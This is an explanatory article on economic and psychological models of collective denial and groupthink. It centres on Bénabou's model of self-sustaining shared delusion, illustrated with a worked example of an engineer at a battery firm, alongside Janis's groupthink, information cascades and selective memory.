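# Motivated Belief Suppression in Groups When Payoffs Depend on Others' Beliefs

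## How a person's payoff can depend on other people's beliefs

Belief suppression means denying, avoiding or withholding information because it threatens a belief that a person benefits from keeping. In a group, much of this benefit depends on the other members, because a person's income, standing or peace of mind may depend on what colleagues, superiors or fellow investors believe. Psychologists have written about this as groupthink since the 1970s. Economists later studied it using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

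Suppose Marta is an engineer at a sixty-person firm whose only product is a home battery. She reads a test log in which two cells overheated. If the battery really has a fault, the launch will fail and everyone at the firm will lose their job. She can report the result. She can also decide that the test rig was faulty, skip the follow-up test, or write a summary about the cells that passed.

### Consequences, evaluation and persuasion

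Marta's colleagues' beliefs matter to her because her colleagues act on them. While they think the battery is sound, they keep ordering parts and signing leases, spending money the firm will need when the fault comes out. This affects Marta even if nobody asks her opinion. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), bases its model of collective denial on this effect. In the model, each member's payoff depends partly on his own effort and partly on everyone else's. The share that comes from the others, 1−α, is the members' interdependence. Bénabou's real-world example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have done so at nearly any point.

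Other people's beliefs can also affect a person's payoff through evaluation. Marta's manager has his own view of the battery, and he grades her at the end of the year. Since he cannot inspect the cells, he compares what she tells him with what he already thinks, and a report that contradicts his view may look like careless work. Economists call this motive a career concern. It leads people who disagree with most of the opinions already voiced to keep quiet for fear of seeming incompetent or lazy.

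Marta may also gain from the belief directly, by convincing others of it or by agreeing with people who already hold it. An investor is coming on Thursday, and an engineer who believes in the battery will make the better pitch. *Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review by Amelio and Zimmermann (2023), cites the argument that people need to deceive themselves before they can deceive others. If doubters at this firm eat lunch alone, Marta may also gain company by sharing her colleagues' belief.

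People's private behaviour can show which channel is at work. If Marta is only afraid of her manager, she still believes what she read in the log and will quietly sell her shares, whereas she will keep them if she has talked herself out of believing it. Bénabou uses this contrast to argue against fear of retaliation as a general explanation of failures in organisations and markets. If people were only hiding their true beliefs, those beliefs should have shown in what they did unobserved, and in many cases, including Enron, they did not. A boss who can hear people in private should also want the bad news, yet Enron's chief executive ignored a confidential memo from Sherron Watkins, one of his vice-presidents. The argument is good, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Inertia could also explain why people left their pension money where it was, and cases in which a boss heeded a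 warning are rarely investigated because they rarely end in disaster.

### What people suppress

Some of Marta's options affect what she believes, and others change only what she tells people. If she reads the log and then persuades herself that the rig was faulty, she is in denial, because she has received the bad news and sincerely believes things are better than the evidence warrants. Skipping a free follow-up test is information avoidance, since she has no result yet to deny. Summarizing only the good cells is selective sharing, which means passing on good news more often than bad. Saying nothing because of how the others would react is self-censorship. The opposite of denial is realism, which means accepting the bad news and acting on it.

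Denial and avoidance are easiest to see where no group is involved. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, describes research by Oster and colleagues on Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that a child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting. They followed 700 at-risk people who had not taken the fully accurate genetic test. As symptoms worsened, the probability of disease that clinicians would assign rose towards 99%, but the patients' own estimates stayed close to 40% on average. Fewer than 5% ever took the test, even at that stage. People who tested positive became more likely to retire early, divorce or make large financial changes. Untested people at high risk lived much like people with no risk, which suggests that they were not just saying hopeful things to an interviewer.

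The distinction between self-censorship and denial matters in practice. An anonymous reporting line may help an engineer who is censoring herself, but it does little for one in denial, because she doesn't believe there is a problem to report.

### The working parts of the models

A signal is any piece of evidence that bears on a question without settling it, such as the test log. Bayes' rule gives how much a signal should change a belief. Suppose Marta starts out 90% sure that the battery is sound, and that a faulty design produces a bad log like hers 60% of the time, while a sound design produces one 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 designs like hers, 900 are sound and produce 45 bad logs, while 100 are faulty and produce 60. So 60 of the 105 bad logs come from faulty designs, and after reading hers, Marta should raise her estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to about 57%. A person in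 denial keeps her estimate closer to 10%.

In textbook decision theory, that number can only help her, because she can ignore it if it is no use to her. That changes once the theory includes anticipatory utility, which is the pleasure or dread people feel now from thinking about their future prospects. The models give it a weight, s. She starts dreading the launch tonight, even though it is eight months away. Bénabou notes that s grows with the length of the wait, so people benefit from hopeful beliefs for longer when the outcome is further off. But if she acts on a false belief, she could spend eight more months working on a battery that nobody can sell.

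An externality is an effect, good or bad, of one person's action on someone else's payoff, such as the harm Marta's colleagues do her by spending. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. There can be more than one. If Marta becomes more willing to raise a fault when others raise theirs, speaking up is a strategic complement, and the same firm might settle into a habit of candour or a habit of silence. If a colleague's report makes hers unnecessary, speaking up is a strategic substitute, and she wants to do it less as more people do it. Bénabou applies both terms to realism, and his model's results depend on which one holds.

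### Selective recall

Philosophers have long doubted that people can deceive themselves, because the deceiver would have to both know and not know the same thing. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, avoid this problem by having the knowing and the not knowing happen at different times. A person who hears news today has some influence over what he will remember when he has to act next month. He can dwell on praise, avoid people and places that remind him of a failure, or look for reasons to dismiss a critic. In one of their examples, a researcher who receives a harsh referee report searches hard for signs that the referee has poor taste or a stake in a rival theory. People can deceive themselves this way without being able to delete memories, as long as they recall good news more easily than bad.

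People may want rosy beliefs because they are pleasant and help in convincing others. Bénabou and Tirole stress a third motive, willpower. Someone who expects to be tempted to give up next month has a reason to keep his later self confident. The account of memory works with any of these motives.

The later self, however, can allow for its own forgetting. Charles Darwin made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more readily than welcome ones. A person who knows this about himself will not treat the absence of a bad memory as proof that nothing bad happened. Suppose that a man receives bad news about 30 out of 100 projects and later forgets 20 of those warnings. He then remembers no warning in 90 cases, of which 70 were really free of bad news, so when he remembers no warning he should be 78% confident that there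 was none. If he had forgotten none of the warnings, he could be certain. If he had forgotten all 30, he would learn nothing from remembering no warning, and his confidence would stay at the initial 70%. A self-deceiver therefore partly knows the truth, in the sense that he knows he tends to forget unwelcome facts even though he cannot recall the particular one he forgot.

Forgetting therefore makes good news less reliable too, because in the 70 cases where all was well he can no longer be sure of it. Both honesty and forgetting can also sustain themselves as habits. Someone who is usually honest with himself trusts his memory completely when he recalls no warning, so hiding one would leave him badly overconfident, which gives him good reason to stay honest. A habitual forgetter trusts his memory so little that losing one more warning does hardly any extra damage, so he goes on forgetting.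 Bénabou and Tirole show that both habits can be equilibria for the same person in the same circumstances when his bias toward the present is neither very weak nor very strong.

Two experiments bear on how well memory fits this description. In one, which Bénabou reports, Chew and colleagues gave people four questions from an IQ test. Two months later they showed participants those four and two new ones, and paid them for correctly recalling how they had done. On average, participants were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right as they were to make the opposite mistake. When asked about questions they had never seen, 56% remembered answering correctly and 9% incorrectly. The 2002 model doesn't account for these false memories, because in it people can lose memories but cannot invent them. Zimmermann's experiment, which Marginal Revolution's *The dynamics of motivated beliefs*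 (2020) excerpts, is closer to the model. Participants suppressed the memory of negative feedback about their intelligence, and to some extent of the test itself. Neither experiment shows how far people correct for their own forgetting. Bénabou's equations allow for anything from full correction to none, and self-deception works better when people correct less.

### Janis's groupthink

The best-known account of shared delusion is older than any of these models and much looser. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis compared American policy disasters (the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the crossing into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam) with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He called the pattern he found in the disasters groupthink. The textbook chapter *Groupthink* quotes his later definition,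 a way of thinking in a close-knit group in which "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

Janis named eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think they are invulnerable, rationalise warnings away together, take the group's morality for granted and stereotype outsiders. They put pressure on dissenters, censor themselves and believe that everyone agrees. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", who shield the rest from troubling information. These symptoms involve different kinds of the suppression set out above. Rationalising is denial, self-censorship concerns statements, and mindguards keep facts from reaching other members. Bénabou uses "groupthink" more narrowly, to mean collective denial that harms the group, but he says his model covers every symptom except the mindguards.

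*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews later studies of Janis's cases, including a reanalysis by McCauley that helps distinguish denial from self-censorship. McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions, which gave him six instances of groupthink. In four of them, the members had come to believe what the group believed. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, they had agreed in public without being convinced. These two, among Janis's most famous examples, may therefore be cases of self-censorship rather than denial.

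Later research gave little support to Janis's view that cohesion was central. Janis considered Nixon's circle during the Watergate cover-up his best example, but Raven found that it was not a close-knit group, although loyalty to Nixon bound its members. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve people when only five made the real decisions. Tetlock and colleagues compared ten cases with ideal types of good and bad decision-making, and their results confirmed Janis's classification of his original seven cases. They found strong links from faulty structures and procedures to the pursuit of agreement, but no support for cohesion as a cause.

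The deeper complaint is that Janis drew his theory from the same disasters he offered as evidence for it. He later used Watergate both to test the theory and to add two causes to it, similar outlooks among members and stress from outside threats. A critic writing in The Psychologist observes that Janis relied on case studies and apparently considered experiments and surveys sterile. The critic and Sally Fuller had earlier identified at least four views of what groupthink means. Esser counted hundreds of publications that had cited the theory but only tens that had tested it, most of which found partial support. Janis's symptoms still usefully describe what people in failing groups do, but they do not explain why a sensible person would join in.

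### Following others because they may know something

A crowd can be wrong even when none of its members wants to hold a particular belief. In an information cascade, people set their own evidence aside because other people's choices seem to carry more information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal about its quality and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Ann follows her signal. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

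Now suppose that Ann and Bob both adopt, and that Carol's signal is bad. Her signal cancels Ann's good one, but Bob's choice more likely than not reflects a good signal, so Carol adopts against her own evidence. If each signal is right 70% of the time, she is about 57% likely to be correct. Because she would adopt with either signal, the next person can't infer hers from her choice and faces the same problem, as does everyone after that. With these numbers, the queue locks into the wrong choice about one time in four, however long it is.

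This is commonly called "herding", though economists use the word in several senses. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) prove a related result for people who keep receiving private signals and observing one another's actions. An early consensus can hold for a long time even after every member's own evidence has turned against it. If the signals follow a normal distribution, a group of any size that sees only actions learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their signals. People in this model have no wish to conform, and their payoffs don't depend on what others do.

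In both models, people go wrong because evidence stays private, and pooling it would solve the problem. If Ann, Bob and everyone behind them could see each other's signals, they would eventually settle on the right choice. Pooling would do little at Marta's firm if all sixty people have already read the log and explained it away. Bénabou gives his agents one public signal so that none of his results can come from people inferring what others know. Carol would also welcome another signal, but a person protecting a belief may pay to avoid one.

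It is unclear which mechanism is more common. Bénabou cites laboratory studies in which people overweight their own information and cascades are rare and short-lived. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which professionals followed others' mistaken choices over their own signals. Both mechanisms may operate in a real group, but motivated beliefs differ from simple errors of inference in some ways. People defend motivated beliefs with anger when challenged. These beliefs also lean in the direction the holder would like, which simple errors need not do. Skill in reasoning does not protect against them. Bénabou cites work by Kahan and colleagues in which more numerate people could be more prone to distort evidence on charged subjects such as gun control, though not on neutral ones.

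## Bénabou's model of self-sustaining collective denial

Bénabou argues that a sensible person might join in a group's delusion because colleagues who ignore a warning make the future worse for everyone who depends on them, and a worse future is more tempting to deny. Denial can then spread through a group even when everyone has seen the same warning and nobody is pressing anyone to agree.

### Payoffs and timing

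Suppose that n people share a project. Each chooses whether to work on it, so person i's effort e_i is either 1 or 0, and working costs c. His final payoff is

θ[αe_i + (1−α)e_−i]

Here e_−i is the average effort of the other members, and θ is the value of the project. A share α of a member's payoff comes from his own work, and the rest, 1−α, comes from everyone else's and measures interdependence. When α = 1, only his own effort counts. At the other extreme, α = 1/n, his effort counts as much as each colleague's.

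The project's average value is θ_H if the news about it is good, which happens with probability q, and θ_L if the news is bad. Because these are averages, a project with bad news can still turn out well. θ_H is positive. A colleague who carries on after bad news helps the others somewhat if θ_L is also positive, and harms them if it is negative.

Events take place at three dates. At date 0 everyone receives the same news, and each person decides privately what to make of it. At date 1 he works or stops, and lives with his hopes or fears about the outcome. The payoffs arrive at date 2. His hopes and fears are anticipatory utility, equal to s times the payoff he expects. He also cares about the payoff itself, which he multiplies by a discount factor δ, a number no greater than 1, because it comes later. At date 1 he therefore works if

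(s+δ)α × (the value he expects θ to have) > c

Bénabou assumes that someone who knows the news is bad will stop, while someone who knows only the original odds will work. A member's memory at date 1 therefore determines whether he works.

This condition does not include the others' effort, because the work of Marta's colleagues at the battery firm raises or lowers her payoff by a fixed amount whether or not she works. Bénabou chose his payoffs to rule out the copying found in many economic models, where an action pays more when others take it too. He also gave the members no private information, so they have nothing to learn from watching each other. In the model by Harel and colleagues, where people do have private signals, group size itself does harm, because in a large enough group people's actions reveal almost none of what they know from the second round onwards. In Bénabou's basic model,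 group size matters only because it limits how small α can be.

### Accepting or denying the news

When the news is bad, a member can accept it or record it in his memory as good. He accepts it with probability λ_i. Denial may lower his payoff by m, which could represent the trouble of destroying evidence and avoiding certain people, or the strain of repressing a thought. In an appendix, Bénabou proves that if m is greater than zero, nobody in equilibrium records good news as bad.

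A member who remembers bad news at date 1 knows that it was bad. If he remembers good news, he has to allow for the chance that he rewrote it himself. Bayes' rule gives his confidence that the good news was real:

r(λ_i) = q / [q + (1−q)(1−λ_i)]

For example, the man who forgot 20 of his 30 warnings has q = 0.7 and λ = 1/3, so r is 0.78. A habitual realist has r = 1, and a habitual denier has r = q.

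To see when denial pays, compare what each choice brings him after bad news. Suppose that a fraction λ_−i of the others accept the news and stop, while the remaining 1−λ_−i carry on in denial. If he accepts the news too, he stops, but his deluded colleagues' work still changes his payoff by (1−α)(1−λ_−i)θ_L. He feels this in advance, with weight s, and receives it later, with weight δ. Looking ahead from date 0, his utility is

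Accept: δ(δ+s)(1−α)(1−λ_−i)θ_L

If he denies the bad news, he incurs the cost m of denial and then the cost c of working. His true payoff at date 2 will be [α+(1−α)(1−λ_−i)]θ_L, since he works along with the other deniers. Until then he is more cheerful, because he thinks it likely, with probability r, that the news was good and everybody is working on a project worth θ_H. He assigns probability 1−r to the news having been bad and only him and the other deniers working.

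Deny: −m + δ{−c + δ[α+(1−α)(1−λ_−i)]θ_L} + δs{rθ_H + (1−r)[α+(1−α)(1−λ_−i)]θ_L}

Subtracting the utility of accepting from the utility of denying gives his net incentive to deny, which is equation 9 in the article:

−m − δ[c − (δ+s)αθ_L] + δs·r(λ_i)·[(θ_H−θ_L) + (1−α)λ_−iθ_L]

The expression c − (δ+s)αθ_L is the price of working on a bad project. It consists of the effort itself and whatever that effort does to his own payoff, and it is the same whatever the others do. Everything he gains from denial is in the last part, which is proportional to s, the weight he puts on his feelings, and to r, the degree to which he can believe himself. The final square bracket is easier to read when rearranged as

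θ_H − [α+(1−α)(1−λ_−i)]θ_L

This is the difference between the future he imagines, in which everyone works on a good project, and the future he will get, in which the deniers work on a bad one.

For any given behaviour by the others, a person with a low s accepts bad news every time, and a person with a high s denies it every time. In between, he accepts it some of the time. The more often he denies, the less he can trust his good memories and the less denial gains him, so he settles at the rate where he is indifferent. A higher cost of effort works in the opposite direction to s, because it makes mistakes dearer, so he denies when c is low and accepts when c is high. (The printed version of this lemma has λ = 0 at both ends of the range for c. At the high end it should read λ = 1.)

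### The Mutually Assured Delusion principle

Other people's denial can make a member more or less inclined to deny the truth himself, depending on the sign of θ_L. If θ_L is negative, each colleague in denial makes the true future worse and widens the gap between it and the imagined one, so the member becomes more inclined to deny it. If θ_L is positive, colleagues in denial benefit him by working when they would otherwise have stopped. The truth is then easier to bear, and he is less inclined to deny it. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion (MAD) principle. Realism is a strategic complement when others' denial harms a member and a strategic substitute when it benefits him. Both effects grow stronger as interdependence rises.

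His examples of harmful denial come from firms such as Enron, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, where each additional risky asset that colleagues bought increased the eventual losses. He suggests that denial can be beneficial among bank staff who write ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession, and in team sports and political campaigning.

In this numerical example of the harmful case, payoffs and costs at Marta's firm are in months of pay. If the battery is sound and everyone works, each person gains four months' pay, and if it is faulty and everyone presses on, each loses four (θ_H = 4, θ_L = −4). Good news has a probability of 0.9. Working costs half a month's pay, and a quarter of each person's payoff comes from her own effort (c = 0.5, α = 0.25). Denial costs nothing in itself, and nobody discounts the future (m = 0, δ = 1). Marta's s is 0.3, so expecting to gain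 a month's pay is worth 0.3 of a month's pay to her now.

The bad test log arrives. What each choice is worth to Marta depends on what her colleagues do with it:

| | Effort | Final payoff | Feelings until then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept, Marta accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colleagues accept, Marta denies | −0.5 | −1 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Colleagues deny, Marta accepts | 0 | −3 | −0.9 | −3.9 |
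| Colleagues deny, Marta denies | −0.5 | −4 | +0.96 | −3.54 |

Denial would leave Marta 0.3 worse off if her colleagues are realists, but 0.36 better off if they are deniers. When they are deniers, their spending will cost her three months' pay whatever she believes, but denying the fault replaces her dread (−0.9) with hope (+0.96) in the meantime. Her hope is slightly weaker in the bottom row (0.96 against 1.2) because a habitual denier is only 90% confident in her good memories.

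Suppose the flawed battery would still sell, but at a lower price, so that θ_L is 1. Marta's own work would return a quarter of a month's pay and cost her half a month's, so on selfish grounds she should still stop, but she gains when others keep working. If she trusts her memory fully (r = 1), her incentive to deny is 0.95 when her colleagues are realists and 0.725 when they deny. She denies in both cases because continuing to work by mistake costs her so little. At a lower s, her choice would depend on what her colleagues do. If everyone's s were 0.07, the group would settle where each member accepts bad news about 62% of the time. If members denied more often than that, each would be better off and more willing to accept bad news, which would bring the rate back to that level.

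### Two outcomes in the same group

With harmful denial, no such correction occurs. At Marta's firm, if everyone accepts the bad log, nobody gains by denying it, and if everyone denies it, nobody gains by accepting it. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though everyone ends up far worse off in the second. Bénabou proves that there is a range of s in which this happens whenever

(1−q)(θ_H−θ_L) < (1−α)(−θ_L)

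Both realism and denial are possible outcomes if denial offers a member more hope in a group of deniers than in a group of realists. Among deniers, habitual denial cuts his confidence in good memories from 1 to q, which reduces that hope by (1−q)(θ_H−θ_L). But his colleagues' mistakes give him an additional loss to escape, which increases it by (1−α)(−θ_L). At Marta's firm the reduction is 0.8 and the increase is 3, so the condition holds easily.

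The limits of the range follow from setting the incentive to deny to zero. Collective realism can last as long as s is no higher than

(m/δ + c − δαθ_L) / θ_H

which is 1.5/4, or 0.375, with these numbers. Collective denial can last as long as s is at least

(m/δ + c − δαθ_L) / [αθ_L + q(θ_H−θ_L)]

which is 1.5/6.2, or about 0.24. Below 0.24 everyone accepts bad news, and above 0.375 everyone denies it. Between those values, either can happen. There is also a third equilibrium in which every member accepts bad news about 57% of the time (at s = 0.3), but it is unstable. If people became slightly more candid than that, full realism would be the better choice for each of them, and if they became slightly less candid, full denial would be.

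Someone working entirely for herself (α = 1) would never behave like this. With the same s of 0.3, denying the fault would cost her 3.3 months' pay. This is partly because her own mistake now costs her four months' pay instead of one, but denial would still cost her 1.2 months' pay if she kept her quarter share and had no colleagues contributing. Bénabou proves more generally, in an appendix, that some people would never deceive themselves alone but would always do so in a group. With these numbers, they are the people with s between 0.375 and 1.125.

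The theory is hard to test with case studies because it has two equilibria. Of two firms with the same staff, incentives and news, one could end up in denial and the other realistic, and the model would fit both. The model also doesn't explain how a group reaches one outcome or the other. It is easier to check Bénabou's prediction that people's response to others' optimism should reverse when θ_L changes sign. An experimenter can look for this reversal by varying the payoffs, and a preference for agreeing with the majority would not produce it.

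### What makes denial more likely

Both limits fall when a larger share of each person's payoff comes from others, so denial can take hold even if people care less about their feelings. The table uses the numbers from Marta's firm and changes only that share.

| Share of payoff from others (1−α) | Collective realism can last up to s = | Collective denial can last from s = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 1.41 |
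| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.20 |

In the top row the ranges do not overlap, so there is only ever one equilibrium. (Between 1.125 and 1.41, people deny some of the time.) Once half of the payoff comes from others, the ranges overlap.

Bénabou treats 1−α as a more precise version of Janis's cohesion, and it may also be a better one. Researchers who looked for an effect of cohesion in Janis's cases examined how close-knit the groups were and found little effect. Bénabou's version measures how much members share a fate, which they can do completely even if they dislike one another.

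Ties of this kind are strongest where people can't easily leave. Skills that only one employer needs, a company pension or a professional reputation can all keep someone dependent on colleagues' judgement. So can a problem as large as a national economic crisis or global warming, which nobody can escape alone. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the stock until the last day and so lost their savings along with their jobs. Bénabou notes that they presumably had good access to ways of spreading their risk. Heavy holdings give people a motive for denial, but these employees may have kept their shares because they were already in denial.

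Rare disasters are easier to deny than common ones. Raising the probability of good news from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the minimum s for collective denial from 0.24 to about 0.22, because even a habitual denier can now be 99% confident that all is well. This change doesn't affect the limit for realism. A bigger payoff when things go well lowers both limits. Bénabou concludes that the enterprises most at risk are those with new and complex products, a generally profitable upside and a small chance of catastrophe.

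Worse news often makes people more realistic. A lower θ_L favours realism because it makes Marta's own mistake more expensive. If pressing on with a faulty battery would cost each person twelve months' pay instead of four, Marta would lose 0.08 by denying the fault, even with all her colleagues in denial, and the delusion would collapse.

But worse news also increases the damage that her deluded colleagues will do her, which gives her more to escape from. Bénabou shows that this effect can be the stronger one when members share a fate closely or began with high confidence, so worse news can drive a previously realistic group into denial. His assumptions also require, though he does not stress it, that denial itself be costly. If m is zero, the assumption that people work when they have only the original odds to go on rules this case out. Suppose that denial costs each person two months' pay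 in strain and cover-up, and that everyone's s is 0.53. If the possible loss is four months' pay, collective denial cannot last, because it would need an s of at least 0.56. If the possible loss is eight months' pay, an s of 0.51 is enough. The larger loss makes denial easier to sustain because the cost of denial is fixed, while the benefit of escaping the truth grows as the truth gets worse. Realism remains an equilibrium too, so the worse news makes denial possible but not certain.

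### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, people's feelings rise and fall in proportion to the payoff they expect. Bénabou chose this linear form so that people would neither like nor dislike information for its own sake. People who hate disappointment more than they enjoy hope would have a negative s and would talk themselves into pessimism, but he considers this case less realistic and sets it aside. He also derives a version of the MAD principle without anticipatory utility or forgetting, for people who prefer to learn of risks late.

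The size of s is a harder problem. At Marta's firm, a value of 0.2 leads to realism, 0.4 leads to denial, and 0.3 can lead to either, and Bénabou says anticipatory feelings are much more difficult to measure than material outcomes. There is better evidence that the motive exists. He cites an experiment by Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at some future price and paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still depended on whether they would gain from a high or a low price. This suggests that people distort beliefs about their financial prospects, as the model requires, and not only beliefs about their own merits.

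The assumption that people correct fully for their own forgetting looks more doubtful, but the results do not depend on it. In Bénabou's equations, the degree of correction, χ (chi), multiplies the term (1−q)(1−λ) in the formula for r. At χ = 0, when people make no correction, r is always 1, and Marta's gain from joining a group of deniers rises from 0.36 to 0.60. The condition for two equilibria also no longer includes the confidence that a habitual denier gives up, so any harm from others' denial creates a range with both outcomes.

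Experimental results fit partial correction reasonably well. Bénabou describes experiments by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues in which people received several rounds of accurate information about their IQ rank. (Eil and Rao did the same with physical attractiveness.) In both, people adjusted too little to bad news. Möbius and colleagues found that people also adjusted somewhat too little to good news, as they should if they know they tend to rewrite bad news as good. The bias vanished when the ranks were random, so difficulty with the arithmetic cannot explain it.

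Members also don't have to work out what their colleagues are thinking. In an appendix, Bénabou describes a group that receives bad news repeatedly, in which each person assumes that as many colleagues will carry on as did last time. He also lets s differ between people. With the numbers from Marta's firm, members accept the news in each round if their s is below 1.5/(7−3λ), where λ is the share who accepted it the time before. If everyone accepted the first warning and values of s are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, 88% accept the next warning, then 71%, 54%, 40% and 29%, and the group ends up with about 14% realists. The few who most need hope are the first to deny the news, and the harm they do leads the next few to deny it too. If values of s all lie between 0.25 and 0.35 instead, a group that starts out entirely realistic or entirely in denial stays that way indefinitely.

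*Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2022) raises a later challenge about memory. It models remembering as disclosure, with a person's earlier self choosing which facts to pass on to a later self who has the same preferences. For broad classes of preferences, including ones in which beliefs directly bring pleasure or pain, there is an equilibrium in which the person remembers everything. The usual reasoning in disclosure games helps explain this result, because if good news is always remembered, having no memory implies bad news and forgetting achieves nothing. Bénabou's denier avoids this problem by leaving himself a memory that looks exactly like good news. How far real memory allows such a substitution is an open question, although some people in Chew's experiment did something similar when they recalled correctly answering questions they had never seen.

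Selective memory becomes possible again in Hagenbach and Koessler's model once people sometimes forget facts by accident, because a missing memory then has an innocent explanation. In the working-paper version, they report that people choose to remember only sufficiently good news if forgetting does little material harm, and otherwise only extreme news. Their model has only one person, so it does not overturn the MAD principle, but it does suggest that when mistakes do serious harm, people may forget moderately bad news more easily than very bad news.

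Other theorists avoid the question of memory by letting people choose their beliefs directly. In *First They Came for the Others* (2026), a bystander deciding whether to join a conflict can adopt a reassuring belief about the danger, and a "discipline" parameter limits how far her optimism can depart from Bayes' rule. This approach is simpler to work with, but it assumes a limit on self-deception that Bénabou derives from a person's knowledge of his own habits.

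The single public signal is the model's least realistic assumption, though Bénabou says he could relax it. In a real firm, a colleague who carries on may be in denial or may know something others don't, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Colleagues also talk to each other, whereas the identical people in Bénabou's basic model settle on the same habit without communicating. *Utilitarian Beliefs in Social Networks* (2024) models beliefs as spreading through conversation within social groups, among people who differ in how much they value a belief's comfort relative to its usefulness. This produces fixed camps at the extremes and wavering members between them.

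Real payoffs often interact as well. Bénabou shows that denial is more contagious when Marta's work is worth more if her colleagues also work, because she then loses less by joining them in a mistake. If her work is worth less when they work, as when firms compete to sell the same product, she loses more by joining them. Denial can still spread in that case, but only if her dread of the losses her colleagues will cause outweighs this larger loss.

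The same reasoning produces the opposite error, in which people do nothing because they deny there is a crisis. Bénabou subtracts a constant, κ (kappa), inside the payoff, which becomes θ[αe_i + (1−α)e_−i − κ]. If κ is large enough, a high θ means a crisis in which action is worthwhile but cannot fully repair the damage. Someone who expects others to do nothing faces a worse crisis, so he has more reason to deny it. Bénabou applies this to charity, where researchers have found that people may give less when more victims need help. In his account, each donor can help only a few victims, but all the remaining suffering distresses him. Once the number of victims passes some threshold, the distress of acknowledging the suffering outweighs what he can do about it, and he ignores the news. The threshold depends on how many others he thinks are helping, so over some range of need the same public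 could either give generously or ignore the victims.

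## When shared optimism helps, when it harms, and why bad news is silenced

A group in denial may be better or worse off than one that faces the facts, and the answer can depend on whether the two are compared before or after the news arrives. Bénabou compares them before, from the position of someone designing an organisation who can choose its pay, staff and treatment of dissenters but doesn't know whether the news will be good or bad. In one group, members always accept bad news, and in the other they always deny it.

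### Why false hope adds nothing on average

Denial makes Marta and her colleagues feel better after the bad test log, but good news reassures habitual deniers less, because they can't be sure it was really good.

Suppose the firm develops 100 batteries, of which 90 get good news and 10 get bad, and everyone continues with all of them. Afterwards the members can't tell the two groups apart, so they feel the same confidence about every battery, worth 0.96 of a month's pay. If they knew the truth about the ten bad ones, they would feel dread worth −1.2, so denial improves their mood by 2.16 for each, or 21.6 in total. If they could fully trust the news about the other 90, they would feel hope worth 1.2. Denial lowers their mood by 0.24 for each of these, a total loss of 21.6 that equals the gain.

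The two sums always match if people correct fully for their own forgetting and their feelings rise in proportion to what they expect. Bayes' rule then keeps their average belief equal to the true average, so the total hope that denial adds in the bad cases equals the total it removes in the good ones. The net effect of denial is therefore the damage from pressing on with bad batteries. Each bad battery costs a member half a month's pay in effort and four months' pay in losses. The dread that fits such a loss adds the equivalent of 1.2 months' pay, though members feel it as weaker confidence in all their batteries. The total is 5.7 months' pay for each bad battery, or 0.57 averaged over all 100 batteries.

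In Bénabou's notation, the net value of denial before the news is

(1−q)δ[(δ+s)θ_L − c − m/δ]

The expression in square brackets is what each member gets when everyone carries on after bad news, less the costs of working and of denial. Interdependence, 1−α, helps determine whether denial arises, but it does not appear in the expression because when everyone carries on, each member gets the whole of θ_L, whatever his own share.

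Bénabou concludes that we can judge shared beliefs by their material results, without counting feelings. This is safe when θ_L is zero or negative, because denial then lowers welfare whatever the weight on feelings, s. When θ_L is positive but slightly smaller than the cost of working, s can determine whether denial raises or lowers welfare.

The table shows what each member gains or loses, in months of pay, if everyone denies bad news instead of accepting it. The other numbers come from Marta's firm.

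| | After bad news | After good news | Average before the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_L = −4, s = 0.3 | −3.54 | −0.24 | −0.57 |
| θ_L = 1, s = 0.3 | +1.61 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| θ_L = −4, s = 1.5 | +0.30 | −1.20 | −1.05 |

The middle column may understate the harm because Marta's colleagues can only work or stop. People with more options might also act on their doubts about good news, for instance by building a factory that is too small for a sound battery.

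### Group morale

In the second row of the table, the flawed battery would still sell. If everyone keeps working on it, each member gains a month's pay for half a month's effort. But members who knew the truth would each stop and leave the work to the others, because each receives only a quarter of what they produce. Denial prevents this free riding by keeping everyone working. Bénabou calls such optimism group morale, and uses the word groupthink only for harmful cases like the first row.

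Colleagues' denial can help Marta without helping the group. If θ_L were 0.2, she would still benefit when others carried on, but the group's combined work would produce less value than the effort it took, and denial would lower average welfare by 0.024. At this value of s, shared optimism raises average welfare only if θ_L is above about 0.38.

Groups may also have too little shared optimism. If everyone's s were 0.05 and θ_L were 1, every member would accept the bad news and stop, although each would be 0.055 better off on average if they all ignored it. A member's optimism mostly benefits other people, so he has little reason to stay optimistic. Bénabou calls the MAD principle "rather perverse", since only harmful denial is contagious. A group that needs morale might therefore agree beforehand to ignore bad news, as election canvassers might agree not to read the polls.

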